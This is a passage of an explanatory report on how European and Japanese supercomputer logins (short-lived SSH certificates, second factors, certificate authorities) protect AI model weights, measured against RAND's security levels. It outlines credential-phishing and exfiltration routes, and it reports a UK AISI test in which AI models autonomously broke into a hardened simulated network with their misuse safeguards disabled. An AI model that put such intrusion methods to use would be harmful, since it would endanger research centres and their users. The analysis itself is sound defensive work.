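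Programs that run unattended can't sign in through a browser, so CSCS gives them service accounts with API keys, which are long passwords for software. Someone who steals an API key could presumably keep requesting certificates until somebody cancels the key. A research group can therefore still have a long-lived secret to protect, even though each certificate expires within a day.

ECMWF uses Teleport, a commercial product that combines an access server with a certificate authority. ECMWF says users need a password and a one-time password. According to an older guide, written while the service was still under development, they have to sign in every eight hours. Users can still add ordinary keys to their own `authorized_keys` files on ECMWF's supercomputer, which sits behind the access server, but someone outside with only such a key would have to get past Teleport first.

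Two other centres have gone further in replacing registered keys. CSC's *Setting up SSH keys* says that Finland's national machine, Roihu, accepts SSH connections only with a 24-hour certificate, although CSC still lets most LUMI projects use keys. In Belgium, certificates for the Flemish clusters last 16 hours. The university VUB will switch off ordinary key logins to its cluster on 1 March 2027, and VSC's *Multi Factor Authentication (MFA)* asks users with automated workflows to test certificates before then.

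| System | Certificate lasts | Average time left when stolen | Login needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, platform projects | Unclear | Unclear | MyAccessID, probably with a second factor |
| Isambard-AI | 12 hours | 6 hours | MyAccessID or another approved login |
| Leonardo | 12 hours | 6 hours | Password and one-time password |
| Alps | 1 day by default | 12 hours | Password and second factor |
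| ECMWF | 8 hours in an older guide | 4 hours | Password and one-time password |
| Roihu | 24 hours | 12 hours | CSC or university login |
| Flemish clusters (KU Leuven and VUB) | 16 hours | 8 hours | University login with a second factor |

### When the thief doesn't need the key

CSC describes certificates as an additional authentication factor for SSH. They do add a factor against an attacker who has stolen only a private key, because he also needs a certificate. But they don't add one against an attacker who can get through the web login, since he can make his own key pair and ask the certificate authority to sign it, without access to the user's laptop.

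The web login therefore matters more with certificates than with registered keys. On a system with registered keys, a thief with a university password can often add his own key, but the key may take hours to reach the system, whereas a certificate authority signs it within seconds. If the university accepts a password alone and the authority requires nothing more, anyone with the password can get a 12-hour certificate.

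Malware on the laptop can avoid the web login by waiting until the user has signed in, then using her key agent or typing commands into her open session. It can also copy the key and certificate, if they are stored in files, and send them to the thief.

Malware on a user's laptop might request new certificates in the background. Single sign-on is meant to spare people from retyping their password, and ECMWF's older guide says the login prompt may not appear if the user has recently logged in. Keycloak's approval prompt at Isambard would stop a simple program, but malware that controls the browser could click the button. CSC's portal may make users log in again before it signs a key, which gives them a chance to notice a request they didn't make. GÉANT's design lets users approve the request on a phone, so the laptop never handles the password or second factor.

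A hardware key can stop malware from copying the SSH key, and a certificate authority can sign its public key like any other. BriCS's rules on key types seem to allow hardware keys. The command-line method in DeiC's software accepts only ordinary Ed25519 keys, so users of the EuroHPC platform may not be able to use hardware keys. Even with a hardware key, malware could use a session the user had already opened.

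### Tricking a user into approving a login

A thief can also get a certificate without malware. In one common kind of login, a program displays a web link or QR code, and the user opens it on any device and signs in. This is useful on a machine without a browser, but it also means a thief can start the request and get a user to approve it.

The thief runs the program on his own computer, with his own key, and gets a link to the genuine login page. He emails it to the researcher with a message such as "please confirm your supercomputer account". She signs in with her real password and second factor, and the authority issues a certificate that links his key to her username. A FIDO2 key wouldn't protect her, because it checks that the website is genuine, which it is in this attack.

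DeiC removed a similar method from its software. Users can no longer start a login from the command line because of the risk of CSRF, an attack that makes a victim's browser send a request she didn't intend (DeiC, 2026). They now have to start in the browser. After the user signs in, the page gives her a command containing a temporary code, and she runs the command in her terminal. The certificate goes to whoever runs it, so a thief has to persuade her to send him the command.

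CSC's helper program for Roihu starts in the terminal. After the user logs in on a web page, the page displays a six-digit code, which the user types into the program. A thief who ran the program and sent a user the link would still need that code. Some people will read out a code to a caller who claims to be from support, but that is a much stranger request than asking them to click a link.

Link-based approval is still available. Clifton can display a QR code, and CSCS offers the method for machines without a browser. MyAccessID may also still allow it, since GÉANT tells users they can request certificates with any program that supports this kind of login, and DeiC's software can still issue certificates through a web interface for programs. The approval page could help by naming the computer and location the request came from, but only if users read it.

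### The authority as a target

An intruder who steals the authority's private key can sign a certificate for any user with any expiry date, so short lifetimes give no protection. The login nodes accept these certificates as genuine, so the intruder doesn't need the real users' passwords, phones or hardware keys. Anyone who learned to forge the authority's signature could do the same, which gives centres another reason to follow news about weaknesses in current cryptography.

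DeiC keeps the signing keys for the EuroHPC platform in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who took over the server connected to it could request signatures until staff shut him out, but he couldn't copy the key and use it later. Staff would also have to find and revoke the certificates he had already made. WAYF says that a German security company, Hackmanit, reviewed the software favourably.

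Favaro-Bedford's instructions for installing Conch are less strict. An administrator following them creates the signing key as an ordinary file and stores it in the settings of the cluster that runs the service, where an intruder with enough rights could copy it. These are a contractor's general instructions, and BriCS may protect Isambard's own key differently.

Centres can also limit the damage from a stolen signing key by using separate certificate authorities. A key stolen from CINECA would not work on Alps, because CSCS's login nodes don't trust it. If the whole EuroHPC platform used one key, someone who stole it could log in to every machine that trusts it, at least to accounts that log in through the platform. DeiC's software can run several authorities, each with its own key, but it is unclear whether the platform uses one key or several.

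The software can have flaws too. Almond's *Arbitrary SSH Certificate Revocation on step-ca* describes one that a security audit found in step-ca, the certificate authority software that goes with the `step` program. The flaw let an attacker cancel other people's certificates, which would lock those users out but wouldn't let the attacker in.

If someone steals a centre's signing key, staff can remove the matching public key from the login nodes, and certificates signed with the stolen key will stop working for new connections. Staff then install a new key, and users sign in again. This is much quicker than replacing every user's key, as ARCHER and LRZ had to do in 2020. But staff have to discover the theft first, and a forged certificate looks like any other in the login node's records. Staff could spot a forgery by comparing those records with the certificate authority's list of issued certificates,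 since a certificate that the thief signed elsewhere wouldn't be on it.

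## How far do these login models protect model weights?

The best-known national language models trained on these machines need little protection from theft, because their developers have published the weights. Anyone can download them without a supercomputer account.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | LUMI | 34 billion | Weights, data sources and scripts published |
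| Viking | LUMI | Up to 33 billion | Weights published |
| Salamandra | MareNostrum 5 | Up to 40 billion | Weights and code published |
| Teuken | JUWELS | 7 billion | Chat versions published |
| Swallow | ABCI | Up to 70 billion | Weights published, on the terms of Meta's Llama models |

Openness was the purpose of several of these projects. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) gives the settings and data sources that others would need to repeat the training. BSC's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives about as much detail, and Salamandra's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

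Breaking into LUMI to steal Poro would be pointless because the model's weights are already public. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, says that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

### Why theft could still matter

Every open model is secret at first, because training takes weeks or months and the checkpoints stay in project storage until the developers release a version. BSC, for example, released chat versions of Salamandra before training them to follow human preferences, which it planned to do later. Someone who stole the later versions before their release would gain a head start of perhaps a few months, which is worth little if the developers plan to release the model anyway.

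Private partners have more to lose if their weights are stolen. ABCI sells computing time to companies, and a company that trains a model on its own documents may never publish the model. A thief might also recover some of those documents from the weights, because language models can memorise parts of their training text.

An intruder could also change the weights instead of copying them, which is probably the more serious danger for an open model. If the intruder altered a model just before its release, everyone who downloaded it would get the altered version. The developers can publish a checksum, a short number that changes if the file does, but this helps only if they compute it before the intruder alters the file.

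Finally, a future model might be too dangerous to publish. RAND argues that developers should base release decisions on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. If a public project withheld a model for that reason, one successful theft would undo the decision.

Projects also tend to store copies of their weights in more than one place, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. According to *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025), OpenGPT-X, the German project behind Teuken, used JUWELS, JURECA and a test system for JUPITER, among others. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) also thanks TU Dresden for the machines that ran the model's automatic evaluations, so a copy was presumably stored there.

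### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
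| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed hackers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers these lists as a rough guide and warns against treating them as a compliance standard. The lists also cover guards, suppliers and staff screening, so login rules alone aren't enough to place a centre at any level.

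The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the measures for Level 3 would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Newer work focuses on Level 5, the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns Level 5 into a draft standard for AI data centres, starting with whatever must be planned years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a Level 5 facility that could be built with proven technology. The facility would run finished models and use "data diodes", which let data through in one direction only. Public supercomputers are very different, because thousands of researchers train and test their own programs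 on them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the know-how behind a model. Public research projects usually publish theirs.

### What the levels demand of access

The 2024 report is still the most useful one for judging logins, because it spells out who may touch the weights and how.

Level 1 already requires a second factor for every account with sensitive access. Level 2 requires a hardware key that the user must touch for each sensitive action or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. The German centres that ask for a code once per time window use windows of 1 to 12 hours.

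Level 2 also requires that the weights be encrypted, not kept as an ordinary file on an arbitrary file system, and that the decryption keys be kept in a separate system. On LUMI, the weights are an ordinary file in the project's directory unless the project encrypts them.

Level 3 changes the most for researchers, because nobody may read the weights directly, even with permission. RAND gives three alternatives:

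- Users send requests to a program that a security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns text.
- Users run any code they like next to the weights, but only a trickle of data can come out.
- Users work freely in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection.

RAND also limits the number of people to 100 for the second method and 50 for the third, and allows no more than 20 to be able to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights are not secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The invented project with 40 members exceeds the limit on copying. The separate project for five people would stay within it, but those five would still have direct read access.

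At Level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and two must approve any change to sensitive code. The machines that store the weights must not be shared with other organisations. No login method can meet this last requirement on a public supercomputer, because these machines are built for many organisations to share.

| Demand, and the level where it starts | Registered key or password (LUMI's ordinary projects, MareNostrum 5, Jülich, ABCI 3.0) | Key or password with a code (LRZ, KIT, Miyabi) | Short-lived certificate (Isambard-AI, Leonardo, Alps) |
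|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor (1) | Not for keys on LUMI or ABCI; probably not on MareNostrum 5; unclear on JUWELS and JUPITER | At every login, or once per window at KIT | For each certificate on Leonardo and Alps; depends on the university at Isambard-AI |
| Hardware key for sensitive actions (2) | Not documented | Not documented as a requirement | Administrators only, at Isambard-AI |
| Access only for people who need it (1) | Project members | Project members | Project members; one account per project at Isambard-AI |
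| Security software on users' devices (2) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| No direct reading of weights (3) | Members can open the files | Not documented | Not documented |
| Several people approve a full copy (3) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Cap on the amount of outgoing data (3) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Checks for unusual access (3) | Not documented | LRZ expected in 2020 to notice large transfers | Log monitoring day and night at Isambard-AI |

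A centre may have some of these measures without documenting them. Centres write their guides to help people log in, and a centre that watches for large downloads has good reason not to publish the threshold. But a project leader who relies on an undocumented measure should ask the centre whether it exists.

### How long does a copy take?

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes

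1,120 / 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

A thief may not need to download the full-size weights. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual size, so the thief could shrink the file on the supercomputer first and then download 35 GB.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
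| 70 billion parameters, shrunk to 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Salamandra's largest model | 81 GB | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| A very large model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

A 12-hour certificate therefore doesn't prevent copying, because it lasts longer than the download in eleven of these twelve cases. The exception is the very large model over a slow connection.

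A limit on outgoing data works much better. RAND's example lets 400 kilobytes an hour out of the server that holds the weights. At that rate even the 35 GB version would take

35,000,000 / 400 = 87,500 hours, or about ten years.

RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and some of its numbers don't suit smaller ones. It suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Fifty people pooling their quotas, or one intruder with all their accounts, could take the 35 GB version in under a month. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Its other rule of thumb, 1% of the model's size per year, scales with the model, and for the 35 GB version that is 350 MB a year, or about 40 KB an hour.

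### If someone steals a credential

A second factor at every login helps most here, especially a hardware key. Short-lived certificates do little against a thief who is quick.

Once an attacker has logged in, the remaining protection is that someone might notice the theft. A 140 GB download is hard to distinguish from ordinary work on a machine whose users routinely move terabytes. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no real user has any reason to open, and setting an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that such traps work. They may suit a small project better than most places, since five people can agree never to touch the fake copy, but the centre would have to record who opens it.

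### If a project member is dishonest

The login does not stop a member who steals the weights, because she has a real account and phone and a valid certificate. A passport check only makes it easier to identify her afterwards. RAND's Level 2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

A researcher who gives away model weights may not know she is doing anything wrong. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service can pose as someone else and tailor its story to the target. A researcher who believes in open science, for example, might happily share a checkpoint with someone pretending to be a colleague who wants to reproduce her results.

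The controls that help are letting fewer people read the weights and restricting how users can run the model, as with the question-and-answer service suggested earlier for testers. Even a restricted service needs some care. If a program returns one chosen weight at a time, a user could copy a 70-billion-weight model by running the program 70 billion times.

Colleagues can also help detect insider theft. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues are less likely to notice such behaviour in a project whose members work at ten universities and meet on video calls.

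### If the attacker has administrator rights

Neither the login nor a short membership list protects the weights from this attacker.

Fast repairs help, and the centres did well at them in 2026. RAND's Level 3 allows seven days to install a critical update on production systems, and LRZ and LUMI reopened within hours of closing for the Copy Fail flaw. But an intruder who knew of a flaw before everyone else could have exploited it before the centres knew they had to close.

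If a project stores its weights encrypted and releases the key only to its own jobs, an attacker who controls only a login node can copy the file but can't use it. If the attacker also controls a compute node where one of those jobs is running, they can read the decrypted weights from its memory.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly recommended confidential computing to close that gap. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory, decrypts them only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there, so even an administrator can't read them. In mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for production use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access. None of the centres' login guides mentions confidential computing.

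For now, the simplest protection is to keep valuable weights on the shared machine for as short a time as possible. Keeping old checkpoints as encrypted backups elsewhere is safer than leaving them in project storage.

### What can AI attackers do?

Attacks on well-protected networks used to require scarce experts, but a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff also use Isambard-AI, suggests this is changing. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

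The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike in its earlier test networks, the institute planted no weakness for the models to find. The models started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems.

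| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own theories about the network and built tools they lacked, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier test networks.

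*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automatic protection was running on the network's computers, but nobody was watching for intruders. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models skip a step by pretending to be inside the network.

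That mistake may affect the comparison with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could reliably exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. The two tests also used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Zero Energy was a small Windows network. Supercomputers run Linux and have a different layout, and nobody has published a similar test on one. But unlike Zero Energy, a supercomputer has thousands of ordinary accounts that an attacker could steal, and each one gives access to the inside of the system. From there, the attacker needs a flaw like Copy Fail, and these AI models are getting better at finding flaws.

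RAND's levels sort attackers by their money, staff and skill. If a model can do several days of expert work for $168, a small criminal group may be able to attempt attacks that RAND expected only from much larger groups. Safeguards on the public versions of such a model should make this harder, but they would not restrain someone who had stolen its weights and could run it themselves. This is one reason to protect weights.

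How quickly a site responds to an attack also matters. In 2020 the University of Bath took its supercomputer offline 40 hours after the first warning email. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished a day before the shutdown.

### What does the EU code require, and of whom?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's security commitments apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

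Companies that sign this part of the code must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. They must protect unreleased weights with measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption, and keep a register of everywhere the weights are stored. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

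The open national models fall well below the threshold. A common estimate of the calculations in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text). Poro 34B was trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (34 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>,

or a fiftieth of the threshold.

The newest machines could cross the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 chips. Assuming each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, the whole machine would reach 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in about 12 days. Nobody is likely to get all of JUPITER for that long, but a tenth of it would reach the same total in four months.

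The duties would then fall on the organisation that provides the model. A company that trained on JUPITER would have to make sure that Jülich's storage and logins met the company's commitments, even though Jülich had not signed any. BSC runs MareNostrum 5 and develops Salamandra, so it would be both the provider of the model and the operator of the computer if one of its models were ever that large.

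### What would stricter access cost open science?

Hardware keys are cheap. At about €18 each, two for every one of LUMI's roughly 7,000 users would cost

7,000 × 2 × €18 = €252,000,

plus the work of helping people who lose them. For the five people in the invented project the bill would be €180.

The Level 3 measures are a far greater burden, mostly because they would restrict research. A limit of 40 kilobytes an hour, about 20 pages of plain text, would be unworkable for a climate scientist who needs to download terabytes of results. RAND says popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings breaks its Level 3 rules because the software needs full access to the weights. Level 3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is a lot for an academic centre.

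Applying such rules to everyone would make little sense while most of the models on these machines are meant for publication. Students and small groups, who have the fewest other places to train a model, would lose the most. RAND's experts also disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity and collaboration the most, so the benefit is uncertain even for secret models.

A centre could instead offer stricter conditions to the few projects that need them: hardware keys without exceptions, encrypted storage, a short list of people with read access and an alarm on large downloads. These conditions would slow the projects' work. A company that needed everything in Level 3 would also have to pay for storage and computers that nobody else used, so it might as well build or rent its own.
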